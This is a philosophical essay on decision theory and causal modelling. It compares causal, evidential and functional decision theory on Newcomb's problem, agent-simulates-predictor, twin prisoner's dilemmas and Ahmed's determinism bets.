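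Ordinary causal graphs can describe this case without a loop. Each program reads the other's code, which exists before either program acts. The graph therefore needs a variable for each program's code, with arrows from both variables to both acts, but no arrow between the acts. Suppose that after the second program has finished, a technician changes its output to "betray". The first program still cooperates, because it read the code and not the output. If the technician instead rewrites the second program's code before the game, the first program may well betray. By the usual test of intervention, the code causes the cooperation and neither act causes the other.

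This graph has no variable for the proof. Each program finds its own copy of the proof during its own run, and both searches succeed for the same mathematical reason. Garrabrant wants to put that reason before both runs, but it isn't an event in either computer, so a graph that contains only physical events can't include it. Some theories add a variable for such logical facts.

### Whether the loop is there

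The graph for agent simulates predictor (ASP) also has no loop. The agent's program and the predictor's program both have arrows to PREDICTION, and PREDICTION has an arrow to BOX. The two programs also have arrows to a separate variable, COMPUTED PREDICTION, which is the answer the agent gets when it simulates the predictor. COMPUTED PREDICTION and the agent's program have arrows to ACT. Every arrow points forward in physical time. The prediction depends on the agent's program, so the act doesn't come before the prediction in this graph.

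Someone who counts only physical causes will therefore reject the claim that the act comes before the prediction. Garrabrant makes this claim because of his view about how agents should choose. He agrees that a person simulating every atom in Newcomb's problem could usefully say that the predictor fills the boxes first. But those atoms make up an agent, and he thinks the agent "shouldn't make decisions as though it were helpless to change anything". A causal decision theorist would answer that the agent is helpless to change what is in the boxes. The argument for a loop therefore assumes something that defenders of CDT deny, so it isn't neutral evidence against them.

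The arrow from the prediction to the act is also doubtful. Drescher's agent takes both boxes whatever prediction it computes, so changing the prediction would change the agent's run, which includes the result of the simulation, but not what the agent takes. The prediction is therefore upstream of F but not of C, because every run it can lead to ends with two-boxing. This supports Garrabrant's diagnosis that the loop comes from confusing a variable with a coarser version of itself. The loop is harder to avoid if the agent's choice varies with the prediction, as when an agent always does what is predicted or always does the opposite.

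Garrabrant thinks a mild form of the problem arises whenever an agent decides using a model of the consequences. Filan objects that such models can be wrong. If he plays a move in Go and the opponent's reply surprises him, what happened did not determine what he expected. Several readers of the essay similarly argued that people have accidents and lose money on shares because they act on forecasts of the future rather than on the future itself.

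Garrabrant accepts this objection. He says that if a model is only a noisy approximation of what happens, there won't really be an arrow between them. If the model is exact, he advises against drawing an arrow from the real event to the model. He says anyone who insists on a graph should at least use an undirected line to show that the two are logically connected, but he prefers to give up graphs altogether.

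This concession narrows the argument. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, its prediction isn't a coarse version of the agent's run, because the same run can occur with either prediction. The graph with a common cause handles that case. In the formal versions of ASP, the prediction can be exactly right, so an outside observer can treat it as a coarse version of the run. But an agent that computes the prediction by formal proof can't also prove that the prediction will match its act.

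Garrabrant replies that exact determination can be useful in a simplified model even if the world doesn't contain it. Two calculators aren't perfectly linked, since one could break, but a high-level model can treat their answers as always the same. This is a good reason to want graphs that can handle exact copies, but a weaker reason to think the world has no true set of variables, because a more detailed model would include the ways the calculators can differ.

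### Whether coarse versions come first

The idea that coarse versions come first fits Garrabrant's examples but conflicts with other accounts of logical order. The essay *time is homogeneous sequentially composable determination* lists several meanings of "before", including one based on logical implication. If A implies B but B does not imply A, then B comes after A, because one first knows A and then draws the consequence. A full description of the agent's run implies that the agent takes both boxes, but the fact that it takes both boxes does not imply the full description, so by this standard the fine version comes first.

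The same essay also describes an order based on computation, in which one step comes before another if the second needs its result. A program that sorts a list by merging, for example, has to sort each half before it can combine them. In ASP this order seems to depend on who is computing. The agent has to go through all the detailed steps (the fine facts) before it reaches its choice (the coarse fact), while the predictor can prove what the choice will be without going through those steps.

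In a reply to *Saving Time*, Vladimir Nesov wrote that physics needs a concept of time but decision-making may not. He suggested that the order in decision problems is an artefact of how we solve a set of constraints. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 have one solution, x = 6 and y = 4. We can solve for either number first, but that doesn't make it earlier than the other.

ASP can also be written as three constraints: the box is full if and only if the prediction is "one-box"; the prediction matches the act; and the agent responds to the prediction as its program dictates. Depending on the program, zero, one or two combinations of act, prediction and box contents satisfy all three. On this view, the arrows between the act and the prediction are two ways of reading the same constraint, so there is no loop to remove.

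Treating the problem as a set of constraints removes the loop, but an agent deciding what to do still needs a way to evaluate its options. If the agent always two-boxes, no combination that satisfies the constraints has it one-boxing, so the constraints don't determine what it would have gotten by one-boxing.

Nesov later took logical time more seriously, adding in May 2022 that agents should perhaps reason in a way that respects it. That month, in a comment on *Against Time in Agent Models* (johnswentworth, 2022), he described an order borrowed from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies spaces through their "open" sets. One point is stronger than another if it belongs to every open set that contains the other. If we think of open sets as propositions, every proposition true of the weaker point is also true of the stronger one. Nesov places stronger points in the future of weaker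 ones, so more detailed descriptions come later, as they do in Garrabrant's examples.

### What could tell two copies apart

The copy-swapping step is most convincing when we have only observational data. Suppose that X′ is an exact copy of X and that Y depends on X. Once we know X, learning X′ tells us nothing more about Y. Methods for inferring graphs from data treat this as a sign that no arrow connects X′ and Y. But once we know X′, learning X tells us nothing more about Y either, so the same reasoning removes the arrow between X and Y. Y is then connected to neither of them, although it depends on both. This is one reason why, as Garrabrant told Filan, inferring causes from data is much harder when some variables exactly determine others.

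Garrabrant concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether Y is "looking at" X or X′. Similarly, if a graph has one variable for an agent and another for a coarser version of the same agent, he doesn't know which should have the outgoing arrows.

One reader of the essay answered that the copies play different roles. In the graph of ASP above, PREDICTION and COMPUTED PREDICTION always have the same value, but they are different events in different places. Only PREDICTION has an arrow to BOX, and only COMPUTED PREDICTION has an arrow to ACT. If we swapped the two variables, the graph would falsely imply that someone could change what is in the opaque box by tampering with the agent's simulation so that it gives the wrong answer.

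Someone who denies variable realism can accept all of this. If someone could tamper with the simulation, the two predictions differ in some possible worlds. Once those worlds are included, the two variables divide the set of worlds differently, so they were never exact copies. The realist can reply that we need to know the causal facts before we can say what happens in the added worlds. We know that the box would stay the same because we know how the machines are connected. The two sides agree about the result of every experiment but disagree about whether the causal connections explain the pattern of possible worlds or only describe it.

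Realism is easier to defend when variables that carry the same information describe separate events. Two thermometers in the same room are separate in this way, because one can break while the other keeps working. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit, by contrast, are two descriptions of one property. Nobody thinks there is a fact about which of them melts ice, and a realist can count them as a single variable.

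C and C′ are hard to classify because C has two possible readings. If C is the predictor's output, it is a physical event before the agent's run, and C′ is a fact about how the run ends. They have different locations, so the realist has a reason not to swap them. If C is the abstract fact that the agent takes both boxes, C and C′ are the same fact under two names, and it is hard to see what could make one earlier than the other. Garrabrant needs the abstract reading for the FairBots, where he places a proof before both runs.

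The swap could also change what CDT recommends. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong, and one copy of the act is upstream of both the prediction and the agent's hand movement, while the other is downstream of the prediction. CDT recommends one-boxing if choosing means setting the upstream copy, and two-boxing, as usual, if it means setting the downstream copy. An agent that uses CDT therefore has to know which copy it controls, and it can't work this out from the information in the copies if they are exactly alike.

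### An incomplete graph or no complete graph

A loop can also mean that a graph leaves something out. A heater warms a room, and a thermostat switches the heater off once the room is warm enough. If the graph has one variable for the heater and one for the temperature, the arrows form a loop. Using separate variables for each minute removes the loop, because the heater at 9:00 affects the temperature at 9:01, which affects the heater at 9:02. In his essay for MIRI, Garrabrant accepts that a graph with this kind of feedback loop simplifies a system that also extends through time, but he thinks the simplification is useful.

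A realist can treat ASP in the same way. The graph with one variable for the act was too simple, and a graph with separate variables for the two programs, the prediction, and the agent's simulation of the prediction has no loop. To show that no complete graph exists, the argument would have to show that every sufficiently detailed graph still has a loop or depends on an arbitrary choice between copies. The copy-swapping step does not show this. One can always add a redundant variable to a graph, but that doesn't make the original graph wrong, just as adding a Fahrenheit scale to a thermometer doesn't make the Celsius scale wrong. Garrabrant could still object that the detailed graph leaves out the logical connection between the act and the prediction, but this will persuade only those who think the connection should matter to the agent's choice.

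The conclusion about information also doesn't show that there is no one true set of variables. If a variable is any way of dividing up the possible worlds, the four worlds of Newcomb's problem have 15 variables, counting the trivial one that puts all four worlds in a single group. A graph with ten yes-or-no variables can describe 1,024 worlds, and there are 2¹⁰²³ − 1 yes-or-no questions about those worlds. Denying variable realism means that the ten questions in the graph aren't special just because someone drew them. But one set of questions might still be better than all the others because of how the answers are related, for example if they are independent of each other.

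## One causal structure: the causal decision theorist's case

Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) starts with a letter she received from TIAA-CREF, a company that insures college teachers. The company told her that its life insurance customers live longer, on average, than those of commercial insurers that serve the general public, but that this did not mean she would live longer if she bought a policy.

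Suppose that 70% of college teachers and 50% of other people live to 80, whichever company insures them. If teachers make up 90% of TIAA's customers and 10% of a rival's, 68% of TIAA's customers and 52% of the rival's reach 80, although neither policy affects anyone's health. The gap disappears if we compare teachers with teachers, but to tell that this is the right comparison, we need to know something about what causes long life. The wrong comparison can also hide a real effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only people with the same blood pressure will make it look useless. Cartwright concludes that causes reliably raise the probability of their effects only among cases that are alike in their other causes, so nobody can define an effective strategy in purely statistical terms.

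Causal decision theorists say that one-boxing is correlated with a full box, as having a TIAA policy is with a long life, but doesn't cause the box to be full. An evidential decision theorist can answer that Cartwright already knows she is a college teacher, and that among college teachers, having a policy isn't evidence of a long life. The two theories disagree when the agent doesn't know which group she belongs to, as in Newcomb's problem.

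Cartwright's argument leaves open what causal facts are. She thought that effective strategies require more than the Humean view allows, since on that view causation is only a matter of what regularly occurs together. *Humean Effective Strategies* (Hoefer 2003) defends a Humean view of objective probabilities against her. Her argument also does not pick out one list of variables. It supports the claim that rational choice depends on causal facts, but those facts might be stated equally well using different lists.

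### Two-boxing when the agent knows the contents

A causal decision theorist can accept the loop-free graph of agent simulates predictor (ASP), in which every arrow points forward in time. They can then say that ASP differs from ordinary Newcomb only in how much the agent knows.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives an argument for two-boxing, adapted from Nozick, that fits ASP well. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would see that taking both boxes paid $1,000 more, whether the box was full or empty. On this argument, you should do what you know a better-informed version of yourself would do. In ASP, the agent becomes that better-informed self by running the predictor's program. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because its advice never depended on how likely the opaque box was to be full.

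On this view, the agent that leaves with $1,000 could not have gotten a million, because its box was already empty. It could get $0 or $1,000, and it took the $1,000. An agent that the predictor expects to one-box can get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and it takes the smaller amount. It ends up richer because the predictor rewards irrationality, as a rich eccentric might pay people to believe something false.

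The same graph shows why a tendency to one-box can be worth having. The agent's program affects the prediction, so if the agent could rewrite its program before the predictor examined it, CDT would recommend becoming a predictable one-boxer. Once the box is empty, CDT recommends taking both boxes. These recommendations don't conflict, because they concern interventions on different variables, the program and the act. Someone who objects that CDT agents end up poor is judging their programs, not the acts that CDT evaluates.

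### Averaging over causal hypotheses

An agent doesn't have to know the causal structure to use CDT. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives the formula that David Lewis proposed in 1981:

U(A) = Σₖ C(K) · V(A, K)

Here K ranges over dependency hypotheses, each a complete description of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its actions. C(K) is the agent's degree of belief in K, and V(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true. Ordinary Newcomb has two relevant hypotheses, one for a full box and one for an empty box.

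The formula doesn't adjust the probability of K for the act, so it would go wrong if the act could influence which K was true. Lewis argued that this can't happen. If the agent had such an influence, a complete hypothesis would include it, and that hypothesis would be true whatever the agent did. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what outcome an act would lead to, but he thought there was a fact about what the chance of each outcome would be.

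James Joyce objected that people can't think about hypotheses this detailed, let alone assign probabilities to them. Stern therefore replaces them with pairs, each consisting of a causal graph and a set of objective chances for its variables:

U(a) = Σₖ C(K) · V(do(A = a), K)

Each pair of a graph and a set of chances must satisfy the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know the values of a variable's parents, we learn nothing more about it from other variables that aren't downstream of it. An agent considering two graphs, with two possible sets of chances for each, averages over four hypotheses.

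Stern lets the agent choose the variables. The agent's list must meet the same requirement about common causes as Sjölander's, but it can leave out many other variables. A true graph of a few variables is compatible with more detailed true graphs of many. The theory therefore needs causal facts but not a canonical causal model, and the agent doesn't need to know which graph is true.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem gives probability q to a causal graph on which one-boxing makes the opaque box full and two-boxing makes it empty. It gives the remaining 1 − q to the usual graph, on which the box is full with probability p whatever the agent does.

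U(one-box) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

When we subtract the expected value of two-boxing from that of one-boxing, the terms containing p cancel, leaving q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value when q exceeds 0.001. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.01, for example, one-boxing is worth $505,000 and two-boxing $496,000. A CDT agent should take both boxes only if it is at least 99.9% sure of the usual causal order. That order is stipulated in the story, but a person who really met such a predictor might be less sure of it.

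Simulating the predictor doesn't change this threshold, because the agent learns what is in the box but not whether the contents depend on the choice. An agent who computes that the box is empty can still give credence q to the unusual graph, on which the box is empty if the agent is going to take both boxes. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so one-boxing is still worth more if q exceeds 0.001.

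The calculation assumes that one of the two graphs is true. If Garrabrant's copy-swapping step is right and there is no fact about which copy of the act comes before the prediction, then it is unclear what q would be the probability of.

Predictors also create a difficulty for Stern, who models a decision as an intervention, which must be independent of the act's other causes. But Newcomb's predictor foresees the decision itself. If people who decide to one-box usually find a full box, the decision is correlated with the prediction and doesn't count as an intervention in Stern's sense. A causal decision theorist can reply that do(ACT = one-box) is only a supposition used to work out what the act would lead to, and doesn't have to describe how the agent comes to act. People who reason causally also disagree about which choice is right, and Wolfgang Spohn has made a causal case for one-boxing.

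### Does the story describe two games?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, conclude that the story is underspecified. They treat it as a game whose players set the conditional probabilities in a graph called a Bayes net, and argue that the cases for one-boxing and two-boxing assume incompatible nets connecting the choice and the prediction. An earlier version with the same title (2009) assigns the two lines of reasoning to imaginary players called Realist and Fearful. We can use either player's net, but using both risks inconsistency.

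If the predictor is 99% accurate for each choice, she predicts one-boxing for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers. But if the prediction is statistically independent of the choice, those two percentages must be equal, so no single set of probabilities can meet both conditions.

But as Neal's reply implies, CDT's case for two-boxing requires only that the choice have no causal effect on the prediction. The graph in which the choice and the prediction share a common cause meets this requirement and still allows the predictor to be accurate.

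Wolpert and Benford also claim that the paradox and its solution stay the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice. A causal decision theorist can't accept this, because CDT would recommend one-boxing if the choice came first and could affect the prediction. Wolpert and Benford's argument therefore doesn't use the causal order that matters to CDT. Even if the story fits two games, each could still have one true causal structure.

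### Could the agent be the simulation?

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student, offers a way for CDT to recommend one-boxing without backward causation. The post assumes that a reliable predictor almost certainly works by simulating the agent in detail. The agent then can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, it chooses before the predictor fills the boxes, and its choice affects what goes in them.

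The post also assumes that a simulated agent would want the real agent to do well. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being the simulation. If it is, it gives even odds to what the real agent will choose. If it is real, it gives even odds to whether the box is full. The expected payoffs are:

| | If simulated | If real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
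| Two-box | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing gets the real agent $1 million, plus $1,000 if the real agent takes both boxes. With these payoffs, CDT recommends one-boxing if the probability of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

One commenter objected that this is still backward causation. The student replied that the simulated agent and the real agent are separate agents, and that only the simulated agent's earlier choice affects the prediction. Another commenter compared this to knowing that you are descended from a famous person but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. CDT can handle this as ordinary ignorance. The graph has two variables for acts at different times, and the agent averages over which one it controls.

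This argument doesn't apply to ASP, where the predictor doesn't simulate the agent. The post defends its assumption by pointing out that an agent could base its choice on a complicated internal process, such as a person's attempt to choose at random, that only a detailed simulation would capture. But this shows only that some agents are hard to predict without simulating them. Drescher's agent is easy to predict because it takes both boxes whatever the prediction is.

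An agent in ASP may also be able to work out that it is real. It can run the predictor's entire program, and a predictor with far less computing power couldn't simulate an agent doing this. Unless the predictor gave a simulated agent a made-up result, an agent that finishes the calculation is the real one, so CDT again recommends two-boxing.

### What stays fixed under determinism

Suppose a program is going to take both boxes, and we want to know what would have happened if it had taken only one. We could keep its code the same and imagine that the hardware malfunctioned at the last moment. The predictor examined the same code, so the opaque box would still be empty. Or we could imagine that the code was different all along, in which case the predictor might have filled the box. The case for two-boxing relies on the first answer.

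If the laws of nature are deterministic, the same question arises about people, because the past and the laws together allow only one act. If you had acted otherwise, either the past would have been different or a law would have failed. On Lewis's account, the nearest possible world where you act otherwise has the same history as ours until about the time of the act, when a small "miracle" breaks one of our laws.

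Arif Ahmed devised bets that pose a problem for this answer. In Kment's version of one bet, you are certain that determinism is true, and you can either raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that you keep it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

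You can't affect P, because it concerns only the past and the laws. If its probability is p, CDT values raising your arm at 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11p − 10 dollars, so it recommends raising it. But P is true if and only if you keep your arm down, so you can be certain that you will lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you keep it down. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down. The bet works like a Newcomb problem in which the state of the universe yesterday plays the role of a perfect predictor, so a causal decision theorist who rejects CDT's answer here has to explain why the same reasoning is right in Newcomb's problem.

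In Ahmed's other case, you are confident that L is a true deterministic law. You must assert either L or its negation, and you care only about saying something true. On Lewis's account, CDT can't prefer asserting L. Suppose that if you asserted L, you would be right. Then the past and L together lead to your asserting it. In the nearest world where you deny L instead, the past is the same, so L must fail there and your denial is true. The chance that you would be right is therefore at least as high if you deny L. Keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary solves both cases, but Kment constructs a bet about the laws in which that approach recommends a sure loss.

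Joyce defends CDT's answer to a bet like the one on the past. He thinks that if your act is already determined, you don't face a real choice, so you should evaluate your options assuming that it isn't. Kment responds with a bet about determinism. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone almost certain of determinism should bet against it.

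### A proof against CDT and Fusco's reply

Adam Elga turned Ahmed's cases into a proof, which Fusco (2023) tries to answer in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Let D be a deterministic theory you are confident in. Let H be the proposition that the universe started in a state from which D leads to your raising your hand. In the first problem, you bet that D is true by raising your hand, or that D is false by keeping it down, for the same prize. It seems that you should raise it. In the second, you get a million if H is true, plus a thousand if you keep your hand down. CDT implies that you should keep it down.

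Elga assumes that supposing an act never gives any probability to a combination that D rules out. Simplified, the proof runs as follows:

1. You should raise your hand in the first problem only if D is more likely, supposing you raise it, than not-D is, supposing you keep it down.
2. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true. So, supposing you raise it, H is at least as likely as D.
3. If you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false. So, supposing you keep it down, not-D is at least as likely as H.
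4. H is therefore more likely supposing you raise your hand than supposing you keep it down.
5. If the extra thousand is small enough compared with the million, you should raise your hand in the second problem too.

Fusco accepts the mathematics but denies that the two calculations must use the same probabilities. As a CDT agent leans towards an act, it becomes more confident that a good predictor foresaw that act. The payoffs affect which act it leans towards, so the same agent can start both problems with the same probabilities and end up with different ones.

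In her example, a person in Hoboken, New Jersey, is 75% confident that she will stay there rather than go to Secaucus. In one problem, an excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going 0.25 × $15 = $3.75, so she leans towards staying and becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In the other problem, a second predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he predicted that she would stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever he predicted. Going is $5 better either way, so she goes. If she faces both problems at once, the combined payoffs make a third problem in which neither act is always better, so CDT isn't committed to going.

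This answers the charge that CDT can't give both of the answers Elga considers, but it doesn't solve Ahmed's bet on the past. For every p, CDT values raising your arm $9 more than keeping it down, so it still recommends raising your arm if the probabilities change during deliberation.

### Keeping unaffected facts fixed

Kment changes CDT instead. He doubts that choosing well means choosing the act that causes the best results. Suppose pressing your button would cause the world to improve tomorrow, but Mary is certain to press hers later tonight, with the same effect. You have no reason to press yours, because the world will improve anyway. Kment thinks causal facts matter because they determine what to hold fixed when evaluating an act.

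His rule is to hold fixed everything your decision doesn't causally affect and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. If you are certain of determinism, supposing that you raise your arm means supposing that the past and the laws led to your raising it. P is then false, and you lose $1. The resulting theory uses EDT to the extent that you think unaffected facts determine your act, and CDT to the extent that you think they don't.

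Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate and you think the box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that unaffected facts settle your choice, Kment's rule agrees with EDT, and one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead. If you are certain that they make one choice 99.99% likely but don't settle it, the rule agrees with CDT, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Kment replies that such a large jump from such a small difference isn't surprising, because your probability that the box is full, given that unaffected facts allow one-boxing, also jumps.

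Kment's theory therefore needs causal facts, but it can recommend one-boxing in an ordinary Newcomb problem. In ASP, its advice changes once the agent has computed that the box is empty. The agent's choice doesn't causally affect whether the box is empty, so the agent holds that fact fixed and should take both boxes, as long as it still thinks one-boxing is possible.

J. Dmitri Gallow proposed in 2023 that both the past and the laws can stay fixed when we suppose that you had acted otherwise. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, explains the proposal and raises eleven objections. Gallow uses small causal models whose variables must be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. One correct model has a variable for your act and another for whether the actual laws hold, with no arrow between them, so changing the act leaves the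 laws unbroken. Another correct model replaces the laws variable with one for the initial conditions of the universe, and changing the act leaves those conditions the same. No correct model has all three variables, because the actual laws and initial conditions together rule out any other act. So if you had acted otherwise, the laws would have held, and the initial conditions would have been the same, but we can't conclude that both would have been true together.

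Some of Schwarz's objections concern which variables a model may contain. Xanthippe becomes a widow at the moment her husband Socrates dies. If her being widowed counts as a variable, Gallow's rules make it a cause of Socrates' death. Gallow replied in the comments that a variable should depend only on what happens in the region where the event takes place, which rules out this one. Schwarz agrees that causal models need some such restriction, but worries that it would also rule out a variable for whether the laws hold. A restriction like this excludes some variables whatever information they carry. This is closer to variable realism than to Garrabrant's view, though it may still allow many sets of variables.

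Schwarz also objects that Gallow's theory recommends accepting a bet that the laws are unbroken and a bet that the initial conditions are what they are, but makes no recommendation about a single bet that depends on both. Gallow called this a good argument and said he takes no position on whether two facts that are each outside your control must also be outside your control taken together.

If Gallow is right, a causal decision theorist can accept causal facts without accepting that one graph contains them all. Schwarz had assumed that any two correct partial models of the world's causal structure could be combined into a larger one, and he asked whether Gallow's view made the total structure impossible to represent. Gallow replied that existing models can't always be combined, but that the set of all correct models could represent the whole, and that it would be worth developing models that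 allow overlapping variables. Schwarz answered that such a model would undermine the proposal, because it would have to show what happens to the laws and the initial conditions when you act otherwise. Either the initial conditions would change, a law would fail, or the model would describe something impossible, and Gallow's proposal was meant to avoid all three.

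## Adding the agent's computation to the graph

A causal decision theorist evaluates one-boxing by intervening on the agent's physical act. Other writers intervene instead on the output of the agent's decision procedure. They think the usual graph of Newcomb's problem leaves out this variable, which lies upstream of both the prediction and the act.

### Three variables an agent could set

Anna Salamon's LessWrong post *Decision theory* (2009) points out that an agent must decide which variable to set before it can apply Pearl's interventions to its own choices, and that Pearl's method doesn't specify which one.

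Salamon gives three candidates:

1. The agent's physical act. The agent then has to treat its act as uncorrelated with the prediction, so it takes both boxes. This is CDT.
2. The agent's "innards", meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its movements. The predictor has scanned this circuitry, so it is upstream of the prediction, and the agent takes one box.
3. The output of the abstract computation that the circuitry carries out. This is also upstream of the prediction, and the agent again takes one box.

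The second and third candidates lead to different choices when an agent plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma against another that probably runs the same algorithm but can't examine the first agent's circuitry. An agent that sets its circuitry betrays, because changing its circuitry would have no physical effect on the other agent. An agent that sets the algorithm's output cooperates, because it supposes that both agents' choices change together.

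A single graph can contain the algorithm's output, the circuitry and the act. When a reader asked what this graph would look like, another suggested arrows from the output to the circuitry and from the circuitry to the act. An agent could accept every arrow in that graph and still not know which variable to set.

### Functional decision theory

The third candidate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Functional decision theory (FDT), which he later developed with Nate Soares, builds on the same idea. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results.

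Yudkowsky and Soares say that when physical systems compute the same function, they "subjunctively depend" on it. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if humans built one and aliens built the other without any contact. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator wouldn't change the colour of the other.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so Yudkowsky and Soares treat the prediction as depending on the agent's decision function. Their graph replaces PREDISPOSITION with a variable for the function's output, which we can call OUTPUT. It has arrows to ACT and PREDICTION, and the rest of the graph stays the same. FDT's formula is

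FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(OUTPUT = a)]

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is its graph, x is what it has observed and V is the payoff. "Argmax" means the option a with the largest expected payoff. OUTPUT stands for the result of this very calculation, given P, G and x. The agent can have a variable for the result without knowing its value, so this isn't viciously circular.

Intervening on OUTPUT sets the probability that the box is full to 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing. FDT therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, as EDT does, and recommends one-boxing. But the two theories differ on the smoking lesion. A lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so Yudkowsky and Soares draw no arrow from OUTPUT to it. The probability of cancer is then the same whichever option the function outputs, so FDT recommends smoking for the pleasure it brings.

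Yudkowsky supports treating the two cases differently by imagining that we offer a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take one box, starting before the prediction, and one not to smoke, starting before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first and refuse the second, so even CDT distinguishes the two cases when the agent can commit early enough. A causal decision theorist can agree and still recommend two-boxing to an agent who made no commitment.

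FDT also gives clear advice in Death in Damascus, the problem that Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) is named after. In Damascus, Death tells you that he will come for you tomorrow. He works from a book, written in advance, that reliably lists where each person will die. You can stay, or lose a night's sleep fleeing to Aleppo. Under CDT, the more confident you are that you will be in one city, the better the other looks. FDT treats the book as depending on your decision function, so Death will probably find you either way, and you should stay and get some sleep.

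All this advice depends on which variables are downstream of OUTPUT. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an operation that would take any mathematical statement and return what else would be true if that statement were true. They couldn't define one, so FDT requires the graph as an input, as CDT does. They say that perhaps the largest open problem for FDT is how to construct that graph from observation and experiment.

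### One graph, several theories

Mechanised causal graphs generalise Salamon's point. MacDermott and colleagues give each variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of ACT is the agent's decision rule, RULE. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism of PREDICTION depends on RULE, so we no longer need PREDISPOSITION to explain why predictions match acts.

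EDT conditions on ACT, which gives information about RULE and therefore about the prediction. CDT intervenes on ACT, which cuts the arrow from RULE and leaves the prediction unchanged. FDT intervenes on RULE, which changes both the act and the prediction. All three theories can use the same graph of Newcomb's problem, so knowing the one true graph wouldn't be enough for an agent to decide what to do.

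The theories can also disagree about the arrows. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against a twin whose source code is identical to yours. "Changing your decision rule" could mean altering the compiled program on your machine, which would leave your twin's program unchanged. Your rule then has no arrow to your twin's, and the two match only because they have a common cause, the source code. The phrase could also mean changing how that code compiles everywhere, in which case your rule does have an arrow to your twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call the causality in the first case physical and in the second logical.

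| Theory | What it does | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on ACT | One-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets ACT | Two-box | Betray |
| CDT applied to rules | Sets RULE, with physical arrows | One-box | Betray |
| FDT | Sets RULE, with logical arrows | One-box | Cooperate |

The last three rows correspond to Salamon's three candidates. The third row shows that one-boxing doesn't require logical arrows, because the predictor has studied the agent, so a different rule would have physically led to a different prediction. The argument for adding a logical variable therefore has to rely on cases where agents compute the same thing without either influencing the other.

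If both kinds of arrow are legitimate, the twin case has two correct graphs on the same variables, so there is no single correct set of arrows. But logical arrows are harder to establish than physical ones. An experimenter could test physical arrows from RULE by assigning decision rules to people at random and recording what happens. MacDermott and colleagues can't say how anyone could discover logical arrows by observation and experiment, even in principle.

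### What should the agent suppose in ASP?

Mechanised graphs can also remove the apparent loop in agent simulates predictor (ASP). If an agent sees a prediction of its act before choosing, and we draw the prediction as depending on the act, the graph has a cycle. MacDermott and colleagues recommend making accurate predictions depend on the agent's decision rule instead. RULE then has arrows to PREDICTION and ACT, PREDICTION has an arrow to ACT, and there is no cycle. This achieves some of what Garrabrant's coarse and fine variables do, without needing two versions of the act.

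In ASP, however, the agent computes the prediction instead of seeing it. The physical graph has separate variables for the prediction and for the agent's simulation of it, because they are events in different machines. FDT has a reason to merge them. As Levinstein and Soares put it, different implementations of one function have the same result for logical rather than causal reasons. The predictor and the agent both run the predictor's program, so a graph of logical facts needs only one variable, R, for that program's output.

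Suppose the agent has run the program and found that R is "two-box". It now considers setting OUTPUT to "one-box", and FDT has to determine whether R would change too:

| | If R changes with OUTPUT | If R stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If R changes, FDT recommends one-boxing. If it doesn't, FDT gives the same advice as CDT.

The reason for letting R change is the same as in ordinary Newcomb. The predictor is right because it reasoned correctly about the agent's decision procedure, so if that procedure had a different output, a competent predictor would have reached a different conclusion. But the predictor in ASP uses only general facts about how the agent decides, and it isn't obvious that a proof about a function depends on the function in the way a second copy does.

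Letting R change also causes problems. The agent has traced every step of the predictor's program, and it would have to suppose that the same steps produced a different result. The agent also uses R in deciding, so the graph has an arrow from R to OUTPUT, and adding an arrow from OUTPUT to R creates a loop. Intervening on OUTPUT would cut the first arrow, but a graph with a loop doesn't give the agent ordinary probabilities to start from. The agent could avoid this by choosing how to respond to each possible value of R before computing it, as updateless theories do.

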